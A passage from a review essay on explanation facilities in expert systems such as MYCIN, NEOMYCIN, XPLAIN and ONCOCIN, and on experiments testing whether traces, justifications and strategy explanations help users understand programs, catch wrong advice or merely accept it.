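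To show that better justifications were possible, Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholics have weak defenses and can breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs. Readers still had to know that *Diplococcus* lives in the mouth and throat and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

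Clancey argued against putting these causal stages into MYCIN's rules, which would have made the program reason with them and include them in its trace. A physician usually cannot observe how an organism got into the body, and often infers this from the diagnosis afterward. Experts use the causal account to check that everything fits, or when a case puzzles them, but not to find the diagnosis. The account that best explains a rule may therefore differ from the reasoning that produced the advice, and a designer who wants explanations to be both clear and faithful has to reconcile the two.

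Knowing the cause also helps people recognize cases that the rules do not cover. Physicians normally suspect *Coccidioides*, a fungus of California's San Joaquin Valley, in patients who have been there. When a form of meningitis that it causes appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, newspapers reported that unusual winds had carried the organisms from the valley. Someone who knew only that the disease is associated with travel would have had no reason to suspect it in these patients, but someone who knew how it spreads could understand how they were exposed without traveling.

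### How NEOMYCIN separated procedure from medicine

Clancey responded by rebuilding MYCIN as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which was under way by the fall of 1979. The old rules were hard to reuse. He and his colleagues needed many hours with the experts who had written them to work out what each clause was for, which suggests that a newcomer could have learned little from the printed rules.

NEOMYCIN also had to cover more medicine than MYCIN. MYCIN's users already suspected a serious infection when they turned to it, but a student needs to learn when to suspect one. NEOMYCIN therefore started from complaints such as headache and stiff neck and considered other explanations, including cancer and injury. With so many possibilities, it could not work down from the most general category as MYCIN did. Instead, certain findings immediately triggered the hypothesis of a particular disease, which the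 program then compared with competing diagnoses. Physicians call the list of diseases under consideration the differential.

The strategy came largely from Tim Beckett, a physician at Stanford with a reputation as a good teacher. Clancey and Reed Letsinger recorded his classes in 1980. When a student asked very specific questions, Beckett would interrupt and suggest some general ones first. He would also warn the class to consider all the important broad possibilities before narrowing down. Much of this advice contained no medical terms, so Clancey thought a program could represent it separately from the medical knowledge.

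*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) reports that NEOMYCIN had 30 tasks and 74 metarules. A task is a goal of the diagnostic procedure, such as testing a hypothesis. A metarule is a way to carry out a task, and it can call further tasks. Neither the tasks nor the metarules mention medicine. MYCIN had a few metarules too, but they named particular diseases and organisms. One, for pelvic abscesses, makes MYCIN try rules about one group of bacteria before rules about another. It doesn't include the general principle of considering common causes first, or the fact that the first group is the more common cause.

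For example, Hasling and colleagues follow a consultation about Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. At one point NEOMYCIN's task is to test a hypothesis, in this case tuberculosis.

1. One metarule for this task applies when a piece of information would make the current hypothesis more likely. NEOMYCIN searches its medical knowledge for information that fits this description.
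2. It finds a rule that connects tuberculosis with granulomas, which are small clumps of inflamed tissue.
3. It asks Mary's physician whether she has a history of them.
4. It records the task, the hypothesis, the metarule that called the task, the metarule that succeeded, the medical rule and the question. Hasling and colleagues call this record an audit trail.

If the physician types WHY, NEOMYCIN finds the metarule behind its question and fills in a stored translation of that rule with details from the audit trail. It answers that it is trying to decide whether Mary has tuberculosis, and that a history of granulomas makes this more likely. Its earlier question about fever came from a different metarule for the same task, so its answer then was that fever is strongly associated with infection.

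Typing WHY repeatedly moves up through NEOMYCIN's tasks. The program first explains that it asks how severe Mary's headache is because severity is one of the features that characterize a headache. It then explains that the headache is a new finding, which it must characterize before using it in the diagnosis, and next that it is gathering the main complaints. In MYCIN, the same command would have led from one medical rule to another.

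NEOMYCIN can also answer in abstract form, leaving out the details of the case. For the headache, its abstract answer is that a piece of information it can request characterizes the finding under consideration. This is harder to follow during a consultation than the concrete answer, but it states a principle that a student could apply to other findings, such as a cough.

HOW lists the steps NEOMYCIN has taken in a task, the current step and sometimes the next one. For a broad task, the list is a short overview. If the physician asks how NEOMYCIN is developing the differential, it answers that it has formed a general idea of the problem, has refined the possibilities with specific questions, and is now looking into the patient's history. For a narrow task, the list can be tedious. When the physician asks how it is testing for tuberculosis, the answer has eight lines, four of which state that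 it gave, or will give, thorough consideration to any recent findings.

The later version that Clancey described in 1986 therefore mentioned a task only if the program had turned to something new, such as a particular hypothesis. This shortened the explanation without making it false, but the reader now depended on the designers' view of which steps were interesting.

### The two programs' answers compared

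Hasling and colleagues print sample answers from both programs. Each program has asked a different question about Mary's circumstances, and the physician has typed WHY.

| | MYCIN | NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the physician | Does Mary live in a crowded environment? | Has Mary been hospitalized recently? |
| Purpose | To help determine which organisms might be causing the infection | To round out the diagnosis by looking generally at her medical history |
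| Reason | She has bacterial meningitis and the stain showed no organisms, so crowding would be weakly suggestive evidence (.2) for *Neisseria* | There are general questions, not yet asked, that could help |
| Source | Rule 533, by Yu | None given |

NEOMYCIN's answer explains where the question belongs in the diagnosis, which MYCIN could not do. A physician could use it to object that the program has turned to general questions too soon, or has abandoned a promising hypothesis. But it contains very little medicine to check. MYCIN's answer contains a definite claim about crowding and *Neisseria*, with a figure and an author, and a specialist could dispute any part of it.

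NEOMYCIN's answers about fever and granulomas express medical claims in words, "strongly associated" and "more likely", without a figure. Users could ask separately for the evidence behind a hypothesis. The program also used different wording for programmers and physicians. Programmers would see that fever "triggers" infection, meaning that it makes the program consider infection, while physicians would see that fever "is strongly associated with" infection. The physicians' wording is more natural, but it turns a statement about the program into one about the world, so a physician could agree with it without realizing that it describes how NEOMYCIN chooses what to consider.

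MYCIN's answers were therefore probably more useful than NEOMYCIN's for finding a false rule. NEOMYCIN's were better suited to criticizing the order of an investigation or learning how to conduct one.

### The evidence that it helped anyone

Hasling and colleagues describe the effect on users in one sentence, which says that "trials" showed people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy. They do not report how many people took part, what the participants did or how anyone judged the result. The finding is plausible, since "developing the differential" means little to someone who does not know which diseases cause headaches. It is also a problem for a teaching program, because students are the users most likely to lack that knowledge.

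Clancey's own experience was a little more encouraging. When Beckett gave him cases to solve, knowing the strategy helped him ask good questions, such as what the serious and common causes were. But he often lacked the medical knowledge to carry out the procedure, and he needed someone else to answer his questions. He also analyzed the reasoning of Beckett's best student and found that it followed the procedure Beckett taught. But this was one student, chosen for being good and taught by a person rather than a program. Clancey claims only that it proves such a case can exist.

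Clancey's 1986 review covers six years of the project and describes no experiment comparing people with and without NEOMYCIN's explanations. GUIDON-WATCH, a graphical display he built with Mark Richer, let users browse the medical knowledge and watch NEOMYCIN search the tree of diseases, with each disease blinking as the program considered it. Clancey reports no test of the display with users. Another program, ODYSSEUS, tried to infer what a student was thinking from the questions they asked. Its developers tested it, but on "synthetic" students, which were altered versions of NEOMYCIN.

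The case for strategic explanations rested on Clancey's argument about what MYCIN left out. That argument convincingly shows that MYCIN could not answer certain reasonable questions, but it does not show whether people make better decisions when a program can answer them. Researchers later tested trace, justification and strategy explanations on auditors, and the next section covers that experiment.

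In NEOMYCIN, Clancey concentrated on strategy and structure, partly to avoid what he calls the "bottomless pit" of support, so the program did less to explain why its medical rules were true. It also could not justify its strategy. Hasling and colleagues leave for future work the questions of why a metarule failed, why the metarules came in a particular order, and what justified them, which are much the same questions Clancey had asked about MYCIN's rules.

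Clancey acknowledged in 1986 that the same criticism could be made of NEOMYCIN, and wrote that "there is apparently no end to this criticism". For example, NEOMYCIN's metarules used several names for a hypothesis, but nothing recorded that the names referred to the same kind of thing. The program could diagnose without this information, but the explanation program needed it. Clancey and Conrad Bock tried rewriting the metarules' conditions, and the interpreter that applied them, in a form of logic that other programs could examine. This made NEOMYCIN about ten times slower and the procedure too obscure for people to read. They went back to the old interpreter and kept the logic only for the conditions, which they translated into faster code.

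By then Clancey had also come to think that a diagnosis is an argument linking each abnormal finding to a process that could have caused it, and that the disease's name is only a label for that argument. He complained that hundreds of expert systems printed such labels without checking that they accounted for all the findings. He proposed a different kind of explanation, a diagram of the argument in which an unexplained finding would appear as a point connected to nothing. This would help an overseer notice such findings, which ordinary traces hide. If someone had entered the patient's kidney disease into the pharmacy program, a similar diagram of its reasoning would have shown the disease unconnected to the rest.

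In 1993 Clancey also revised his view of justifications. He had thought of a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct, but he came to see it as a design rationale, which explains why someone changed the model and what was wrong with the earlier version, given how people were using it. On this view, a justification for the tetracycline rule might include the cases in which physicians had found the age limit too strict or too loose. An overseer could use it to see where the rule had caused trouble before, but not to settle whether the rule was true.

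He also criticized his group for treating the program as an expert and the user as someone with nothing to add. If he could start again, he wrote, he would first show medical students cases that MYCIN handled well, then challenge them to find cases in the clinic where it failed and explain why. This would have trained students to detect errors, and counting the failures they found would have measured that skill.

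### Keeping the reasons or inventing new ones

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, tried to fill the same gap in a different way, by concentrating on support. They built a prototype whose rules were steps in a causal chain, and the program chose which steps to show each reader. MYCIN let users add a number to WHY to get a summary of several rules, but Wallis and Shortliffe had seen that users seldom did this, so they wanted the program to choose the level of detail.

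Users rate their expertise from 1 to 10, and each concept has scores for complexity and importance. The program always mentions the two ends of a chain. In between, it includes concepts whose complexity lies between the user's rating and two points above it. It also includes any concept whose importance is at least two points above the rating.

The example is how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. A user with a rating of 3 learns that the gland raises blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds that bone is breaking down and calcium is building up in the urine. A user with a rating of 6 also learns about the cells that break the bone down. Blood calcium has a complexity of 3, which is too simple for this user, but the program mentions it because its importance is 8.

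Each account matches the program's chain, but the shortest shows only one of the six intermediate steps. If the false step is one of the other five, a user with a rating of 3 cannot find it without asking for more. This may not matter much for a novice, who would be unlikely to recognize the error anyway, but it matters more for an expert who gives a modest rating or who knows one part of the field better than another.

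The prototype explained uncertainty better than MYCIN, whose .8 came with no reasons for the doubt. It could reason from an effect back to its cause, for example from a high level of bilirubin (a product of broken-down blood cells) in the fluid around a fetus to the destruction of the fetus's blood cells. When a user asked about this rule, the program explained how the cause produces the effect and added that the reverse inference is less certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier test. A physician who knew that neither had happened could be more confident in the conclusion.

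Wallis and Shortliffe report no test with users. Like Scott and colleagues, they wanted explanations to help developers and to reassure and teach users. They also wanted explanations to persuade users to accept unexpected advice, but they did not list helping users reject wrong advice as an aim. A program that chooses its words to suit the reader might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

William Swartout, at MIT, argues in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that traces lack justifications because the programmer needs the reasons only while writing the program, and they do not appear in the code. A programmer can add them as ready-made text, but nothing ensures that the text still matches the code after someone changes the code.

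Swartout's system, XPLAIN, gave advice about doses of digitalis, a heart drug. As Wallis and Shortliffe describe it, an expert supplies information to a component called the Writer, which constructs the advisory program and records its decisions. XPLAIN explains the advice using this record, a set of medical principles and a model of the field. Its justifications are therefore faithful in a way that added text is not, because they are based on the reasons that shaped the program.

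XPLAIN could still be wrong. If an expert had given it a false principle connecting prescription status with the risk of bleeding, it would have produced the pharmacy program's Rule 2 along with a faithful account of that principle. But an overseer could at least have examined the principle, which matters because one false principle may lie behind many rules.

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) gave up the link between the explanation and the program's reasoning. They thought that most explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They had written earlier, in *Reconstructive Explanation*, that a good explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and bring in new information. They treated explanation as a separate problem, which a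 program solves after it has the answer, using both the original line of reasoning and further knowledge of the field.

Human experts often explain a conclusion differently from how they reached it. Clancey's physicians did not think through the causes of an infection to reach a diagnosis, but a causal account was the best way to explain it. If the user only wants to know whether the program's advice is right, an independent argument for the advice may be more useful than a record of how the program reached it.

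A good argument can hide a bad derivation. Rule 2 leads the pharmacy program to clear loratadine, which is the right decision, but the rule relies on prescription status, which is the wrong reason. A reconstructed explanation could say, correctly, that loratadine does not affect clotting, and a pharmacist who checked it would rightly approve. Neither the pharmacist nor the program's maintainers would learn that the program had relied on prescription status. If the next customer asked for ibuprofen, a reconstruction that used sound pharmacology should find no good argument for the program's advice to clear it. That would help only if the system reported the failure instead of continuing to search for an argument that sounded good enough.

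## What users asked for, what they consulted and what persuaded them

MYCIN's designers believed that physicians would want explanations, and in 1980 two Stanford researchers asked physicians whether they did. Other researchers later ran experiments to see whether people opened the explanations that programs offered, and whether an explanation made them more willing to accept the programs' advice.

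### What physicians asked for

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports the answers of 146 physicians to a questionnaire about computer programs that give medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and answered before it began. They were 90% of the physicians on the course. The other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians. Almost half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

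One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things that a consultation program should do. The physicians marked each on a five-point scale, which the researchers scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are nine of the 15, in order of rating.

| A consultation program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
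| Show that it understands its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate how physicians think | 0.64 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The physicians ranked explanation first on the list and agreed about it more closely than about any other item. Private practitioners expected less benefit from such programs than academics did, but the two groups made much the same demands, so the high rating for explanation probably does not depend on the mix of physicians who replied.

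Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, "even if it has impressive diagnostic accuracy". The physicians' ratings do not support this. Each statement was rated separately, so nobody had to choose between a program that explains itself and one that is right more often. Both statements about accuracy were also about perfect accuracy, which a physician could consider unrealistic while still caring more about accuracy than about explanations. None of the statements was about being as accurate as a specialist, which would have been a fairer comparison.

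Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterward. Their average rating across all 15 demands rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and the order of the demands did not change. Teach and Shortliffe think the physicians had learned what such programs could do and were serious about their demands. But the course's speakers were 15 researchers who developed consultation programs, so the physicians may have picked up the speakers' priorities.

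The chapter is inconsistent about how far its results apply. In a footnote, the researchers say they cannot generalize with certainty to physicians across the country, because almost everyone in the study had academic ties. On the next page, they say they see no reason to think a national survey would give markedly different results, which is less convincing than the footnote.

This survey is good evidence that a program without explanations would have been less acceptable to physicians. Because it asked what physicians wanted, it can't show whether they would open the explanations, understand them or use them to catch errors. It also doesn't show what kind of explanation they wanted. A physician who agreed with the first statement might have been thinking of a list of rules, the medical reasons behind them, or the strategy that Clancey tried to make explicit in NEOMYCIN.

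We also can't tell from the rating whether physicians wanted explanations to check the advice or to feel comfortable following it. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", which suits the second purpose better. On average, the physicians thought it somewhat unlikely that consultation programs would lead to "cookbook medicine" and weaken their judgment, although their opinions varied widely.

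The survey recorded opinions about programs that most of the respondents had never used, but later researchers treated it as evidence of how physicians behave. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, cite it for the claim that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they cannot understand how the machine reached it. They also write, citing other work, that users could not reject a wrong recommendation without an explanation. This is too strong, since a pharmacist who knows about warfarin can reject the ibuprofen advice without one.

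In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat complain that since MYCIN, people had taken for granted that every knowledge-based system needed explanations. Researchers had worked hard on how to generate them but had no theory of why anyone would use them.

### Whether people opened the explanations

The MYCIN group had already noticed that users seldom asked for the summaries available through WHY. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, blame the need to type a number after the command. Their account of how seldom users asked was an impression and not a count, but as the developers they had no reason to understate the use of their own program.

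*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* (Everett, 1994) reports a controlled experiment in which 260 students used a simulated expert system to match products with production processes, a problem in manufacturing strategy. Some versions of the system displayed explanations automatically and others only on request. The differences between the versions indicated that having to press a single key may affect whether people view an explanation, and so may indirectly affect how adequate they think the system is.

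Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from a larger body of experiments. People will not use explanations if it takes "too much" effort to get them. They find explanations important when something about the advice seems wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to help solve the problem. Gregor and Benbasat advise designers to make each explanation specific to the case and to display it automatically if they can do so unobtrusively, or otherwise to link to it.

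As with MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands, people who open a trace only when a result surprises them will tend to miss errors that look normal. An experienced pharmacist who sees the program clear ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin will be surprised and open the trace. A trainee who doesn't know that the two drugs interact is less likely to open it, despite needing the warning more.

How often users open traces also limits how many errors the traces can reveal. If a program gives 20 pieces of wrong advice and its user opens the trace for five of them, the traces can reveal at most five of the errors. If those five already looked suspicious, the user might have rejected some of them anyway.

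This also makes it misleading to compare people who opened a trace with people who did not. Those who opened one were probably more suspicious or diligent to begin with, so they would catch more errors even if the trace were useless. A fairer experiment would give a random half of the participants access to traces and compare everyone in the two halves, including those who had access but never looked.

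Displaying the trace automatically saves users a keypress, but it doesn't ensure that busy users will read it. In a paper on healthcare expert systems, Darlington cites Mao and Benbasat, who said in 2000 that explanations had failed to appeal to users because they were difficult to understand and ignored the needs of different users. Automatic display solves neither problem.

### ONCOCIN and the physician's own plan

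The Stanford group's next major attempt to reach practicing physicians was ONCOCIN, a rule-based program that advised on cancer treatment protocols. These are detailed plans that specify such things as drugs and doses. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe two main components, one that applies the rules and one that handles the physician's interaction with the program on a high-speed terminal. Their first goal was to show that a rule-based program with explanations could gain acceptance in a busy clinic.

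During testing, however, physicians objected to having to justify themselves to ONCOCIN whenever they wanted to override its decision. The developers responded by having the program critique the physician's treatment plan instead. It still worked out its own plan, but kept it hidden until the physician had entered theirs. It then compared the two step by step, listed the significant differences and offered to explain them. If the physician accepted, ONCOCIN printed the relevant rule in English and added the facts behind it to a list of things the physician could ask about next.

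This design gives physicians a reason to open an explanation, because each one concerns a point where the program's advice conflicts with their plan. Like most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, it also records what they thought before they saw the advice. An overseer who has already made a plan is harder to mislead than one who starts from the program's answer.

The design has two weaknesses as a check on the program. If the physician and ONCOCIN make the same mistake, there is no difference to report and the mistake will go unnoticed. The physician also has to ask for each explanation in turn, which is slow. That may be acceptable when planning a course of cancer treatment, but not in an emergency.

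Acceptance in the clinic would also have been weak evidence that the explanations helped. Physicians might welcome a program because it is fast, saves them from looking up a protocol, or is easy to overrule. To find out whether the explanations contributed, researchers would have to record how often physicians opened them and what they did next.

Later expert systems provided little evidence from practice. Lacave and Díez observed in 2004 that real-world applications seldom used explanation methods, and that most expert systems of the day gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

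### What persuaded auditors

The best-known experiment on the three kinds of explanation is reported in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995). In a laboratory, 20 practicing auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that performed auditing tasks. The system gave trace, justification and strategy explanations, and Ye and Johnson studied how these changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions.

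The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors. Justifications, which explain why a rule is true, were more effective than records of which rules the system had applied or accounts of its overall plan.

Gregor and Benbasat explain the appeal of justifications using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In this model, data support a claim, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing gives reasons to believe the warrant. In the pharmacy program's second step, the claim is that ibuprofen does not raise the risk of bleeding, the data are that it is available without a prescription, and the warrant is Rule 2. A trace contains all three but no backing, so it gives a reader who doubts Rule 2 no reason to accept it.

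A justification supplies the backing for a rule, which can make a reader more or less likely to notice that the rule is wrong. Rule 2 has no sound justification, but it is easy to write a persuasive one. For example, the justification could be that regulators allow people to buy a medicine without a prescription only if it is safe to use without a doctor's supervision. This is roughly true and makes Rule 2 sound official, but it doesn't follow that the medicine is safe for someone who takes warfarin. The justification might help a pharmacist notice this gap sooner, but it might also remove a customer's doubts about the rule.

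The experiment was small, with 20 auditors. Ye published a separate paper in 1995 that also involved 20 auditors, ten experts and ten novices. Both papers may draw on the same experiment, so it would be unwise to count them as two independent results.

Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgment and have serious consequences, but people cannot easily verify whether a decision was correct. Explanations will probably be influential there, because people who can't check the answer have to judge it by the reasons. But in such a field, it is also hard to say whether the auditors should have changed their minds. The justification helped them if the system's conclusion was right, but moved them toward overreliance if it was wrong.

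### What traces and justifications did for students

Everett's experiment with the 260 students complements the one with auditors because it measured what people learned as well as what they thought of the system. It varied the content of the explanations and confirmed that each kind of content was linked to a function.

| Content of the explanation | Function it promoted |
|---|---|
| Facts | Clarification |
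| Trace | Duplication: the user can reproduce the reasoning |
| Justification | Ratification: the user endorses the conclusion |

Everett found that traces helped people reproduce a program's reasoning, which is some of the best evidence from the period that traces are useful. Being able to reproduce the reasoning shows that someone understands the program, but not necessarily the subject. A student who could reproduce the pharmacy program's reasoning perfectly would also wrongly clear the ibuprofen.

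Most of the students' opinions of the system were strongly linked to whether it gave justifications. This was true even of how easy they found the system to use, although the justifications did not change its actual ease of use. Everett suggests that people's acceptance of an expert system may depend on this one feature.

The ease-of-use result casts doubt on the other ratings. The students seem to have formed a good general impression of a system that gave justifications, and then rated everything about it more highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. If this effect can raise the rating of something that hasn't improved, it can also raise people's ratings of how well they understand the system. Questionnaires about clarity or trust would then mostly measure how much people liked the explanation.

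Justifications were the kind of explanation that persuaded both the auditors and the students, but traditional rule-based systems do not record them. Derivation traces, which these systems can print with almost no extra work, mainly helped people follow what the system had done.

### The explanation effect

A less flattering interpretation of all these gains in acceptance is that they reflect the explanation effect. Psychologists have found that when people explain why something might be true, they come to think it is more likely to be true. This can happen even when they know that what they are explaining is hypothetical. A common account is that thinking through one possibility brings supporting reasons to mind and leaves less attention for the alternatives.

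An expert system's explanation might work the same way. A reader who follows the argument for a conclusion spends that time thinking about why it could be right, and may then agree with it more, whether or not they should.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a large review of research on explanations, describes a study in which Swinney had 41 auditors read printouts from an expert system instead of using it themselves. According to the review, Swinney did not evaluate how good the explanations were. A study of this kind therefore cannot distinguish auditors who responded to good reasons from those who responded merely to being given reasons.

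*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) reports a forecasting experiment that separates the explanation from the advice more clearly. It studied a decision support system (DSS), a program that bases its advice on a model, such as a statistical forecast, instead of a set of expert rules. In the experiment, 116 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey each saw 30 graphs of past figures. Each graph came with a forecast of the next figure, a range that should contain that figure 95% of the time, and a written explanation. The students then made their own final forecasts.

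Everyone received the same graphs and forecasts. The researchers varied only the explanations, which were long or short and expressed strong or weak confidence. They measured acceptance by how little the students adjusted the forecasts.

The students accepted the ranges more readily when the explanations were long and confident, although the forecasts were identical in every condition. The researchers had assigned the confident wording as part of the experiment, so it did not indicate which forecasts were reliable. The students may have been applying a habit that usually works, because an adviser's confidence can be a useful sign of expertise in ordinary life, but a program's designer can give any advice the same confident tone.

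Explanations with more informative content were also more persuasive, so the students were probably responding to substance as well as style. These explanations were justifications in ordinary prose, and a list of MYCIN's rules would sound much less confident. However, Gönül and colleagues also describe an earlier forecasting experiment, by Lawrence and others, that included something closer to a trace. One group received a technical explanation of the forecasting method, and another received a managerial explanation of what the forecast meant. Both increased acceptance.

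Gönül and colleagues had good reason to want more acceptance, because people who use forecasting programs often make the forecasts worse by adjusting them. In earlier experiments, students ignored a program's good advice even when they could see it outperforming them and were paid for their results. When a program is much better than its users, an explanation that persuades them indiscriminately will improve their decisions on average. But it will not make them better overseers, because a user who accepts everything adds nothing to the program's accuracy.

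### Reasoning backward from acceptance

Gönül and colleagues summarize Dhaliwal and Benbasat's theory, which is behind much of this research. In this theory, people learn from using explanations. Learning improves their decisions and their opinion of the system, and both improvements lead them to accept it. Some evidence supports the early steps. Gregor and Benbasat conclude from the experiments they review that well-designed explanations have improved people's performance and learning, and Everett's students learned to reproduce the system's reasoning.

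Acceptance alone doesn't show that people have learned something, because it can also come from a confident tone or a halo effect. People also take advice partly to share responsibility for a decision, especially when an error would have serious consequences. An auditor may value a justification because it would look good in the file if someone later questioned the decision. That is a sensible reason to prefer a system that gives justifications, but it doesn't require the auditor to understand the system or believe that it is right.

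Experiments that include wrong advice can show whether a trace or justification improves people's judgment or only persuades them. Ye and Johnson, Everett, and Gönül and colleagues did not separate right advice from wrong in their main findings, so those findings could reflect either effect. Later experiments included deliberately wrong advice.

Researchers can also test understanding without giving wrong advice, by asking people to work something out from the rules they have read. Everett's finding about traces suggests people should do well on this test, at least when the reasoning is short enough to follow.

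## Tests of whether people understand rules and proofs they are shown

In most of the comprehension tests below, participants read rules instead of a trace, so they had to carry out the derivation themselves. People who are given a trace don't need to do this for the case it covers, but they do need to do it to predict the program's advice on the next case.

### Rules that people could use but not discover

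In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for programs that learn from examples. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same examples alone.

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experiment in which a program met the third standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still cites it as the first, and proposes the same standard as a central goal for programs that do science. Muggleton and colleagues modeled their measure of a program's comprehensibility on school reading tests. It is the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the program briefly and putting it away.

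The rules came from Metagol, a program that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. They described an invented chemistry, in which the rule for an "exothermic" pair of substances had the same structure as the rule for "grandparent". The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules.

Of these students, 22 first saw only examples and tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote something down, and one was right. The researchers left that student out of the comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterward. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33.

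The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 may overstate the effect of the rules, because those students had already taken one version of the test. Comparing the separate group with the first group's initial score gives a smaller gain of about 2.6 points. The initial score is also lower than guessing would produce. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, and guessing yes or no on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. Many students probably declined to guess, so some of the gain may reflect greater willingness to answer.

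Even so, the students learned to apply rules that almost none of them could have found on their own. Overseers need this skill, among others, to check whether advice follows from the rules. The test did not cover whether the rules were true, which nobody could have judged because the chemistry was invented.

### Familiar names and rules that refer to themselves

An earlier experiment in the same paper examined what makes rules hard to follow. The researchers gave 78 students Prolog definitions of four family relations, replacing the relations' names with meaningless ones, and asked seven questions about each. Some students saw definitions that used the words "father" and "mother", while others saw only codes such as "q1". For each student, two of the four definitions came with a helper concept, equivalent to "parent", that could shorten them.

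| Relation | Rules without the helper | Average score (of 7) | Students who identified the relation (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 5.7 | 28 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 5.9 | 50 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 6.2 | 54 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4.2 | 32 |

Students scored best on the longest definition. "Ancestor" was half as long but much harder, probably because it is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself. Someone is your ancestor if they are your parent or the parent of one of your ancestors. Every student took the problems in the order shown, so practice may have raised the third score and tiredness lowered the fourth, but a two-point drop between consecutive problems seems too large for tiredness alone to explain.

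Familiar words helped students understand the rules. The helper concept made less difference than the researchers expected, although it cut "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three. For that relation, they found only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.09), among students who saw meaningless codes instead of familiar words and had not yet tried to name the relation.

Students who recognized a relation scored higher on it, by 2.7 points for "ancestor". Recognizing the relation may have made the questions easier, or working through the questions may have led students to recognize it. The researchers asked a random half of the students to name each relation before answering, and this did not improve their answers. Labeling a rule may therefore not make people understand it.

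### When an explanation makes people worse

Explanations can also reduce performance. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a strategy that a program had learned for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Most adults already play that game well, so they disguised it as the Island Game. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories, and win by holding three on the same island or three with the same resource.

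The main analysis compared two groups of 29 people recruited online. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in the first 15 again, this time rotated or flipped. During training, both groups learned which of two moves was correct. One group also saw an explanation, in words and pictures, that the researchers had adapted from the program's rules.

The effect depended on how far ahead the player had to look.

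| Position | The program's rule, in brief | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that after the opponent's reply you can win in two | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player with two pairs wins because the opponent can block only one.

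Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a cognitive window, which sets two limits on a useful explanation. One concerns learning the rules. They treat a learner as someone who searches through all the sets of rules that might be correct. If there are *m* templates for a rule, *p* basic concepts, and at most *j* conditions in each rule, the number of possible sets of *n* rules is

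*m*<sup>*n*</sup> × *p*<sup>(1 + *j*)*n*</sup>.

The game has four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions per rule, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated that people recruited online could take in about two rules and university students about four. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven rules of the full three-move strategy give about 34 billion. When a strategy exceeds people's limit, the researchers expect them to learn only part of it and play worse as a result.

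The other limit is that an explanation can help only if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game. The researchers estimate this effort by adding up the symbols a person must process at each step. A board, for example, counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. The two-move rule reduces the effort because the player can count pairs instead of imagining all the opponent's replies. The one-move rule doesn't reduce it, because that rule is simply the goal of the game.

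This account fits the results, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The researchers estimated the learning limit from participants in the same study and had only three types of position to fit. They also count the lack of a benefit on one-move wins as confirmation, although a small benefit could easily go undetected in groups of 29. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, and the student comparison in the Island Game was seven people against two.

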